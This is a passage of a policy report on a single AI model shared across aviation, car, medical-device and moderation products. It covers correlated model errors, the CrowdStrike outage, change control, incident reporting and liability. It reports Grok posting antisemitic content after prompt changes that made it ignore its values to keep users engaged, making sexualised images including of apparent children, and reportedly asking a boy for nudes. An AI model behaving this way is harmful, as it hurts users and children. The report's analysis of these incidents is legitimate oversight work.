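Newer work mostly confirms that different developers' models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A few of the answers may have been in some models' training data, which could distort these figures.

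Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested seven models as traders in 64 market scenarios. They looked at the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If this part has variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between models, then the average of *N* models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term, so by their measurements even an unlimited number of models would only cut the variance from 0.021 to 0.010. More capable models were more alike. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, but seven models are too few to settle whether it matters.

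Similar behaviour is harmless or even helpful when the models have good information. In simulated markets, prices stayed closer to true values when there were more AI traders. But when Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Whether a group should keep a second developer's model as a backup or checker depends partly on how often the two models would fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately, yet their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had 23 models write a missile-launch decision program in three languages, then ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together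 on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which was the same for every model.

Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) is broader, covering twelve models and 224 programming problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a vote among five programs in that study achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. So a pump maker could reasonably add a second developer's model as a checker, but it shouldn't multiply the two failure rates as though the failures were independent.

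A smaller model is an even weaker backup if its developer trained it on the larger model's outputs, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation could silently pass exploitable defects to every distilled model.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say they think the dangers of relying on one algorithm are overstated. They reject the quick comparison with a single crop that one disease can wipe out, and doubt that using one algorithm makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. But they accept that several algorithms together use information better than one, provided each is about as good as the single one. A group of affiliated companies could fairly reply that its shared model is better than any alternative, though the reply would be stronger if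 the group had tested the alternatives.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best precedent for one change disrupting several industries overnight comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon to many kinds of companies. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file describing new signs of an attack, and the computers began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

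Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. Even so, airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to, from or within the United States that day, and some hospitals postponed most procedures and went back to pen and paper, according to *CrowdStrike failure*. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* links downtime at 759 US hospitals to the outage. In Britain, Sky News went off air for part of the morning.

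The defect was that Falcon supplied 20 values for the file to use, but the file required it to read a 21st, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the checks before release missed this. In earlier tests the 21st field had accepted any value, so Falcon never needed to read it. Four earlier files of the same type had also worked. The program that checked new files was itself written for 21 values, so it passed the faulty one.

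CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the small files, which went to everyone at once. A group that pins a model's weights but lets someone rewrite the system prompt at any time has a similar gap in its precautions.

Withdrawing the file didn't restart the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

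### Grok in July 2025

Musk announced on Friday 4 July 2025 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", according to CBS News. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepares instructions for Grok's account on X. xAI later said the update had brought back some old instructions by mistake. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

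On a Tuesday in 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Some users got it to write violent rape stories. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. xAI noticed the posts that morning but left the update running into the afternoon before disabling the bot. The update was live for 16 hours in total.

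xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. It said it had tested the instructions piece by piece and found that these lines made Grok ignore its "core values" to keep users engaged, and repeat the hatred in the threads it was answering. It removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. It also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in words quoted by Carscoops.

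Tesla's release followed within a day, on 12 July. Musk had announced on the Thursday that Grok would be in cars by the next week at the latest, according to Marcus in *Grok, fresh off its antisemitic turn, is being installed in Teslas*. Tesla first offered Grok only in the United States. It told owners that Grok was in beta and issued no commands to the car, according to ITC.ua (2025). Grok could chat but couldn't turn down the music, according to Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too*.

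| Layer | Grok on X, 8 July | Grok in Teslas, from 12 July | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Apparently a version before Grok 4 | Tesla didn't name the version | Unknown |
| Faulty instructions | Active for 16 hours | xAI had removed them before the launch | No evidence that they were |
| Input | Public threads, some full of hatred | A driver's own questions | No |
| Output | Posts that anyone could read | Answers inside the car | No |

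The products shared a developer and at least one personality, the combative voice of Grok's "Unhinged" mode. Tesla advertised the mode, and SpaceX later listed it as a risk to investors, according to Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*.

xAI's explanation is plausible, because the lines it named fit what Grok did. But outsiders had to take its word for the tests, and its first statement, on 8 July, had talked of updating the model "where training could be improved". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly launched Grok 4 and thought a proper fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Grok 4 officially came out on 9 July, as CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reported.

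If Ringer was right, Tesla could have put the same fault into its cars. If xAI was right, the faulty code served only the account on X, so cars that already had Grok on 8 July would probably not have been affected. Even then, calling the fault "independent" of the model is too strong, because the weights had to be capable of producing the posts that the instructions triggered. A different trigger in a car might have produced similar output.

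The fault also reached the next model, Grok 4, through web search, which neither explanation covers. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. New weights don't protect a product from this kind of fault if it reads the same web pages as the old one. xAI changed the prompts again, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

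### What each sector requires before a change

Change control rules determine which modifications to an approved product need new tests, notice or approval. In all four sectors, these rules predate the practice of replacing a frontier model every few weeks.

In aviation, a change to an approved design is major if it appreciably affects airworthiness, and the authority must then approve it. A company that modifies airborne software does a change impact analysis to find which requirements, code and tests the change affects, and whether the old safety assessment still holds. It then repeats only the affected work. Engineers can do this when someone has changed 40 lines of a program, but retraining can alter every weight in a model. Nobody can tell which behaviour is unchanged afterwards, so a company that retrained a model would have to repeat almost everything.

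These rules don't cover the example maintenance company's task cards. EU rules require the company to manage hazards through its own safety system, which should cover a change of model. US rules have generally not required repair stations to have one.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates to vehicles, though not in the United States. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound process for managing updates. Before each update, it must assess whether the change affects any approved system and, if so, go back to the authority that approved it. It must also ensure that a car can return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails.

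The regulation covers software in the vehicle, so it probably doesn't apply to new model weights on a remote server. US carmakers don't need approval to update either one.

Medical device law has the rule best suited to AI. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks. The maker can then make those changes without seeking a new clearance for each one.

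The pump maker could write a plan under which it adopts a new model version only after the version has handled 30,000 test instructions without an error and nurses have checked the screen text. But the FDA expects the planned changes to be specific, and adopting the developer's next release, whatever it contains, is not a specific change. The plan would work much better if the developer told the pump maker a year ahead what it meant to change, which an affiliated developer could do more easily than an unaffiliated one.

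Media rules are much looser. Platforms decide for themselves which updates count as major changes, and they assess the risks of those changes themselves. If a platform's staff think the new weights are a routine improvement, they can use them the same evening.

### One update on four clocks

If the developer replaces the weights on its servers, it bypasses all these rules at once. The pump maker is then selling a changed device that the FDA hasn't cleared. To comply, the group has to keep several versions running and let each company switch when it is ready.

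Suppose the faulty update is already in all four products and the developer has a corrected version. The table uses invented but plausible waiting times and assumes the group produces 50,000 long instructions a day, of which one in 10,000 loses the word "not".

| Product | What has to happen before the new version goes in | Assumed wait | Reversed instructions in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The platform decides that the change is routine | 1 day | 2 |
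| Car assistant | The carmaker tests it and checks for effects on approved systems | 2 weeks | 28 |
| Task cards | The repair company tests it on its own manuals | 1 month | 1 or 2 |
| Infusion pump | The FDA clears the change, unless a plan already covers it | 4 months | 120 |

Together the products would issue about 150 reversed instructions, most of them to patients. If the developer could correct every product after two days, they would issue only 10. The developer's ability to fix every product is the best argument for a shared model. Four separate models from four suppliers might each contain a similar fault, and each company would have to find and fix its own.

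The correction reaches every company as quickly as the fault did, but it may introduce new faults. Passing 30,000 tests without an error is barely enough to show that the new version reverses fewer instructions than the old one. Those tests don't check for errors in doses, or for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

Freezing the version avoids new faults but keeps the known ones. Suppose researchers publish a way to hide commands in text that a nurse pastes into the pump's software, and only the next version of the model resists it. The FDA generally doesn't require a new clearance for a change made solely to strengthen security, but new weights almost always change other behaviour too, so the update would probably need one. During the four months that clearance takes, the pump would remain vulnerable to a published attack, and its maker would know it. A developer on a six-week schedule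 would release two more versions in that time.

A company should therefore decide whether to freeze the model based on what its product can do without it. The pump can show the nurse's original text, so its maker can avoid both risks by switching the feature off while it waits. A platform that receives millions of posts a day can't go back to human moderators overnight, and would probably do better to take corrections quickly and reverse its mistakes afterwards.

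### Staged release, pinned versions and rollback

A staged release sends an update to a small share of users first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. It would almost certainly have contained the CrowdStrike crash, because the failures were visible within minutes. It would also have limited Grok's posts about Hitler if xAI had tried the new code on 1 per cent of replies and people had reviewed those replies.

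Rare, fluent errors are much harder to catch this way. If 1 per cent of the illustrative group's instructions go through the new version, it handles 500 a day, and it takes 60 days to reach a 95 per cent chance that the new version has dropped the "not" from at least one. At 10 per cent, it takes six days. In either case, the error will go unnoticed unless software or staff compare every output with its source.

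The group could start with moderation, where mistakes are easiest to undo and the platform would process enough text to reveal the fault in a day or two. But that treats the platform's users as test subjects for a pump, and a clean result would be little evidence that the model handles nurses' abbreviations correctly. Each product also needs its own first stage.

Version pinning keeps a company on one version until it chooses to move, which makes the assumption "the product runs version 7" true. The pin has to cover everything that can change the output: the weights, any fine-tuning, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the software that runs the model. By xAI's account, pinning only Grok's weights would not have helped in July 2025, because the weights hadn't changed. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude had made its answers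 worse for some users.

Pinning costs money because the developer has to keep old versions loaded on its servers. A model with more than a trillion parameters takes up many expensive chips, even if the only product still using that version is a pump with 10,000 requests a day, so the developer will want to retire it. The group should agree on an end date for each version, late enough for the slowest company to finish its tests and any regulatory review.

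Rollback means returning to the last good version. For the pump, it may be the quickest lawful repair, because the FDA generally lets a maker restore a device to its last cleared specification without a new submission. Rollback works only if the old version is still available and compatible with the current prompts and tools, so the companies should rehearse it, ideally before every major update. They should also decide in advance who can order it. xAI's engineers spent part of 8 July looking for the faulty lines while the bot kept posting. They could have restored Monday's code first and investigated later.

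A model on a server is easier to roll back than CrowdStrike's update was, since the next request can go to the old weights. But rollback doesn't correct what the model has already written. If the maintenance company reverts after three days, it still has 1,500 task cards to check against the manuals, which takes about 75 hours at three minutes each. Mechanics may already have followed some of those cards, and the aircraft they worked on need inspecting before they fly again.

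## Who reports an incident, and which regulators hear of it

The illustrative maintenance company has to decide whether to report the incident to the aviation authority while its staff recheck 1,500 task cards. The pump maker, the carmaker, the platform and the developer must also decide whether to report, under different rules. Regulators depend heavily on these reports because they rarely observe products in use.

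### What companies must report

The table gives the main duties. Only the last four fall on the model developer.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the report name the underlying model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft repair stations | A serious failure, malfunction or defect of an aircraft or part | 96 hours after discovery | FAA | No |
| EU aviation companies | An event that may pose a significant safety risk, including misleading maintenance data | 72 hours after learning of it | Usually the national aviation authority | No |
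| US crashes, under NHTSA's Standing General Order | A crash with a driving system on at impact or in the 30 seconds before, if it causes, for example, a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment | 5 days after the company learns of it; monthly for some minor crashes of automated vehicles | NHTSA | Only the version of the driving system |
| US vehicle defects | The carmaker decides that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA | No, but it must name the supplier of a defective component |
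| US medical devices | A death or serious injury the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health | FDA | No, only the device |
| EU medical devices | An incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority | No, only the device |
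| Platforms in the US | Apparent child sexual abuse material | As soon as reasonably possible | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | No |
| Platforms in the EU | A suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not expressly |
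| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Not expressly |
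| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not expressly |

A "serious incident" under the AI Act includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The American term "critical safety incident" is much narrower and does not cover, for example, a pump that injures patients because its model dropped a word. It covers injuries that result from stolen or altered weights or from a developer losing control of its model, harm from one of the catastrophic risks that the two state laws define, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely.

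Most of the deadlines run from when a company learns of the problem, so a company that never compares the model's output with the original text may have nothing to report. The developer also depends on its sister companies for information, because its deadline under the Code runs from when it learns that its model was involved. It may not learn that until the pump maker tells it.

The AI Act separately requires makers of high-risk systems to report incidents. This will add little to what the pump's maker must report, because for medical devices the requirement covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while device law covers injuries.

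### Reporting the dropped "not"

Suppose the faulty update produces the following events in the illustrative group.

| Event | Report in the United States | Report in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A checker catches a reversed task card before anyone uses it | None | Within 72 hours, if the card could have caused a significant maintenance error |
| An inspector finds loose bolts on an aircraft that has flown | Within 96 hours, if the defect is serious | Within 72 hours |
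| A driver follows bad towing advice and ruins a motor, but nobody is hurt | None, unless the carmaker decides that the assistant has a safety defect | None, unless the carmaker finds a serious risk |
| A pump tells a patient to restart it, and a nurse steps in | Within 30 days, if a repeat would probably cause serious injury | Within 15 days |
| The same instruction seriously injures a patient | Within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Within 10 days from the pump maker; within 15 from a developer that signed the Code |
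| The platform removes a post that reports a threat | None | No incident report, but an entry in the public database of removals |

The Standing General Order doesn't apply to the towing advice because the car didn't crash with its driving system on. The EU aviation rule is the broadest here, since it covers a mistake that someone caught in time.

Over 30 days, the update produces about 150 reversed instructions: 60 in cars, 58 or 59 on the platform, 30 on pumps and one or two on task cards. Cars and the platform account for nearly four-fifths of these, and their makers would normally send no incident report. The FDA could receive up to 30 reports if the pump maker checked every text, and it might well spot the pattern in the pumps. But the reports would identify the pump by brand and serial number, and the pump maker would not have to add that a carmaker uses the same weights.

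The AI Office has the best chance of connecting the cases because the Code requires the developer to name the model. But it would learn of the injured patient and not the near miss, the towing advice or the task card. It might therefore have only one report about version 7, and that report would look like it described a problem with a pump.

An outsider trying to link the incidents would probably find nothing by searching public reports for the developer's name. The FDA publishes device reports, the FAA publishes reports of aircraft defects, and NHTSA publishes drivers' complaints, but these might not name the developer. One company might write "software error", another "misprinted card", and a driver "the car told me the wrong thing".

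### Grok's sexualised images

The largest known incident involving Grok reached regulators mainly through users, researchers and journalists. xAI introduced "Spicy Mode" for adult subscribers in August 2025. In December it gave all X users tools to create and edit images, according to Virginia's later lawsuit (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Some adult performers used Grok to make sexualised images of themselves, and other users began asking it to undress strangers in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (Axios, 2026) reported on 2 January that one target was a 14-year-old actress.

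The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The group based its estimate on about 100 such images in a sample of 20,000, drawn from some 4.6 million, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Also, not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

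Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. xAI restricted image tools to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". Later in January, xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people. Musk said that month that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualised images of real people, even when the user said the subject had not consented, and NBC News found public examples in April, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

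#### Europe and Britain

The European Commission asked X about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly because of that summer's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal case, asking whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Irish media regulator is taking part in the case, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission was also examining risks from Grok beyond image editing, according to Euronews (2026).

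Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This is persuasive for the Grok account that answers users on X, since X put it there. But if platforms can choose which connected products to assess, the Commission may not hear about the risky ones until after an incident.

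xAI may have owed the AI Office a report as well. It had signed the safety chapter of the Code, and images on this scale could count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, which has a 15-day deadline. Such reports are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI sent one.

In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. But Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, except to require age checks for pornographic ones. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, was not limited in this way and opened an investigation of both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok.

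In October, Ofcom decided to concentrate on illegal content. The one clear result in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is that X fixed a gap in its age checks for pornography, but Ofcom says the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a service. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X had meanwhile met agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly, but Ofcom still had serious concerns.

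#### The American states

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on the 16th, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Arizona also investigated, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. More than two dozen attorneys general from both parties signed a joint letter asking xAI how it would stop Grok from making the images, remove existing ones and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children*.

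xAI blames the users. On 14 July it sued a man it accused of turning ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material, which Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, describes as one of the first such lawsuits by a technology company. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it quickly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways around them.

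Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November over allegations that Grok made child sexual abuse images, which they blame on its design. Virginia cites Grok's published system prompt, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. Both states argue that the companies violated consumer protection law by misleading people about their safeguards. Oregon is suing X, SpaceX and two SpaceX AI companies (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

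New Mexico went further on 1 December and sued Musk himself, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. Its 83-page complaint also relies on consumer protection law (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state says that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of people in New Mexico, including real children (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*). It also alleges that employees, testers and users warned xAI and Musk that Grok produced such material even unprompted, and that managers dismissed the warnings. If New Mexico can prove this, xAI's problem was how its managers handled incident reports, rather than a lack of reports. The state wants a court order, the companies' profits from the alleged violations and $5,000 for each wilful violation (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*).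 The courts have not yet ruled on any of the three states' claims.

| Authority | Target | Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X | Risks of adding Grok to the platform | Undecided on 3 December |
| Ofcom | X | Illegal content | Narrowed on 14 October; update due by the end of the year |
| ICO | X and xAI | Personal data in Grok's development and use | Opened on 3 February |
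| Irish Data Protection Commission | X | Personal data in the images | Opened on 17 February; no decision known |
| French prosecutors | Musk | Several allegations, including complicity in spreading abuse material | Musk ignored a summons in April |
| California | xAI | The making and spread of the images | Cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, X and xAI | Misleading claims about safeguards | Sued on 23 November |
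| New Mexico | Musk, SpaceX, X and xAI | Consumer protection | Sued on 1 December |

Eleven months after the images spread, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had announced a fine over them. The EU's ban on AI tools that make such images took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they curb these apps, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper way to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Such gaps matter more for small apps than for Grok on X, which the AI Office supervises directly.

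### Whether other regulators looked at Grok

No vehicle, aviation or device regulator appears in the public accounts of the image case. This is weak evidence that none of them reviewed Grok, because an agency can question a company for months without announcing it. The absence is also no evidence that an agency found the model safe.

The FAA and FDA would have had little reason to look into the incident, since Grok has no known role in a certified aircraft, a launch system or an approved medical device. NHTSA had more reason because Grok was already in Tesla's cars. But xAI has said that a separate model, Aurora, produces Grok's images, and nothing suggests that the car's assistant could edit photographs, so a fault in the image model might not be present in the car.

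NHTSA could still have learned something about xAI. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A carmaker that relied on xAI to test updates would want to know whether that was true and who was testing the version in its cars. The state lawsuits may eventually produce internal records on this, but Tesla isn't a defendant named in the reports, and the states are suing over images rather than voice assistants.

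### A child's conversation in a Tesla

In October 2025, before the image scandal, former Toronto journalist Farah Nasser told CBC News that Tesla's Grok assistant had asked her 12-year-old son to send it nude pictures. AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* reports that he had first asked about the sugar in his sister's dessert and then discussed the footballers Ronaldo and Messi. Grok had arrived in Canadian Teslas that month.

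The boy had chosen a voice called "Gork", which the menu described as a "lazy male". MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) explains that the setting for adult content was off, but so was the children's mode. Nasser said she would never have let her son pick that voice if the menu had warned her about it. Tesla and xAI didn't answer CBC's questions, apart from what seemed to be an automatic reply that read "Legacy media lies." The public evidence is therefore one family's account. That account is plausible because xAI advertised crude personalities for Grok, but nobody outside the companies has seen the logs.

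It is surprisingly hard to say whose job it was to investigate:

- Transport Canada can act on defects that make a vehicle unsafe, and an obscene question doesn't easily count as one.
- Canada had no online safety regulator, because a bill to create one had lapsed in January 2025.
- The federal privacy commissioner could have asked what the car recorded and where xAI sent it, but had no general power over what a chatbot says to a child.
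- Provincial consumer law may offer the best route, since "lazy male" arguably misdescribed the product.

The FTC would probably handle a similar case in the United States. In September 2025 it ordered xAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots. In Britain, a private conversation with a car's assistant would probably have fallen outside Ofcom's powers for the same reason as images made in the Grok app.

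None of the duties in the first table clearly covers this conversation. There was no crash, mechanical defect or shared post, and no proof of serious harm to health. The conversation is in the OECD's public list of AI incidents. OECD's *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025) calls it a clear case of harm from an AI system, but the explanation is labelled "AI generated" and the page mentions no investigation. A regulator could use the list to find cases worth checking, but not as proof of what happened.

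### Tesla's redacted crash reports

Even when a company clearly has a duty to report an incident, most people may never see the details. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They said that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of crashes it reports under the Standing General Order (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

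Tesla claims that the details are confidential business information. In 2025, when The Washington Post sued NHTSA for such records, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. That concern is reasonable, but safety researchers need the information to make the same assessment.

NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so Tesla's redactions don't prevent it from investigating. NHTSA's website says its chief counsel decides whether information is confidential. The senators infer that NHTSA could reject Tesla's confidentiality claims but doesn't, and they asked why. NHTSA had described the order as an early-warning system for finding defects, not a way to compare companies' safety records. That answers the complaint that it doesn't collect the distances cars have driven, but it is a poor reason to hide the software version,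 because an early warning is more useful if outsiders can see which version it concerns.

NHTSA, like the public, may not hear of some incidents. The order covers only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car nearly hits a child or passes a stopped school bus, both of which former Tesla workers described to Reuters. Tesla also warns that it may miss some events when a car has no mobile connection or a crash damages its communications equipment. In its own published statistics, Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before hitting a wall, the crash would appear in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's figure.

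The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, the number of vehicles in use, and incidents that don't end in a crash. A bill Markey introduced in January would require some of this (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). None of this information would identify a shared model, because the order concerns the driving system and Grok is separate from it. If Grok set a dangerous destination and the car crashed with its driving system on, Tesla would have to report the crash but might not mention that Grok had set the destination.

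Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to report. EU aviation law restricts the use of incident reports so that mechanics and airlines will admit mistakes, which probably explains part of aviation's success in collecting reports of near misses. The aviation authority still gets enough detail to look for patterns, and it can circulate a warning without naming the mechanic.

### What the agencies may tell one another

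Agencies already share a great deal of information, mostly with others that do the same job. The FAA and EASA exchange safety data under a US–EU aviation agreement. Many medical device regulators have a system for warning one another about serious device problems. The European Commission's staff and Ofcom signed an arrangement in 2024 to exchange expertise and technical information on online platforms. The FDA could therefore warn Japan's device regulator about the illustrative pump more easily than it could warn NHTSA.

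The FDA's rules let it share unpublished records with other federal agencies, but a separate law keeps companies' trade secrets largely within its own department. US vehicle law restricts NHTSA even more. NHTSA can show confidential material to officials who enforce that law and publish it if safety requires, but has no general permission to pass it to the FDA. California's fairly permissive rule lets the state send critical safety incident reports to federal and state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but the pump's fault would never lead to such a report.

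Britain has a forum for digital regulators that includes Ofcom, the ICO, and the competition and financial authorities. It helps in cases like Grok's images, where Ofcom and the ICO are investigating the same company. The regulators of aircraft, vehicles and medical devices are not members.

The legal limits on sharing mostly protect documents, and a useful warning may not need to include any. An FDA official could tell NHTSA that a named model sometimes drops the word "not" from long instructions, particularly if the pump maker agreed to the disclosure or had already announced a recall. NHTSA could then question the carmaker and the developer. But the official would first have to know that the group's cars run the same model, and the pump maker doesn't have to mention that in its report to the FDA.

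## Who pays when the shared model causes harm

An incident report may lead a regulator to stop a faulty product, but it doesn't compensate anyone. A patient injured by the illustrative group's pump has to claim damages, and she has several possible defendants. Each company in the group is legally separate, with its own money and defences.

### The pump maker and the developer

Suppose she lives in the United States, followed a reversed instruction to restart her pump, and suffered $5 million in losses from the resulting dangerous dose.

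The patient would probably sue the pump maker first. Under product liability law, which varies by state, a company that sells a defective product must generally pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. A defect can be a manufacturing mistake in one unit (such as a cracked tube), a missing warning, or a design fault. The dropped "not" fits best as a design fault, because every pump uses the same weights. In many states, the patient must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Adding the simple checker that compares the screen text with the nurse's original would be such a design.

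She could also claim negligence, but she would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A pump maker with 30,000 clean tests has a decent defense, at least until the first nurse complains. If the company leaves the feature on after confirming the fault, its conduct becomes much harder to defend, and a jury might add punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating the victim.

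The developer supplied a component. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and its integration made the product defective. The developer would argue that every model makes some mistakes, that it disclosed the error rate, and that the pump maker should have added a checker. That argument is weaker if the developer's engineers spent months working on the pump. Close cooperation between sister companies can make the product safer, but it also makes the developer easier to sue.

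In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied this reasoning to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over her teenage son's suicide, which followed long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She also sued Google, alleging that Google had helped build its own technology into the product. The judge let the component claim against Google proceed, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the case.

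### How a jury divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

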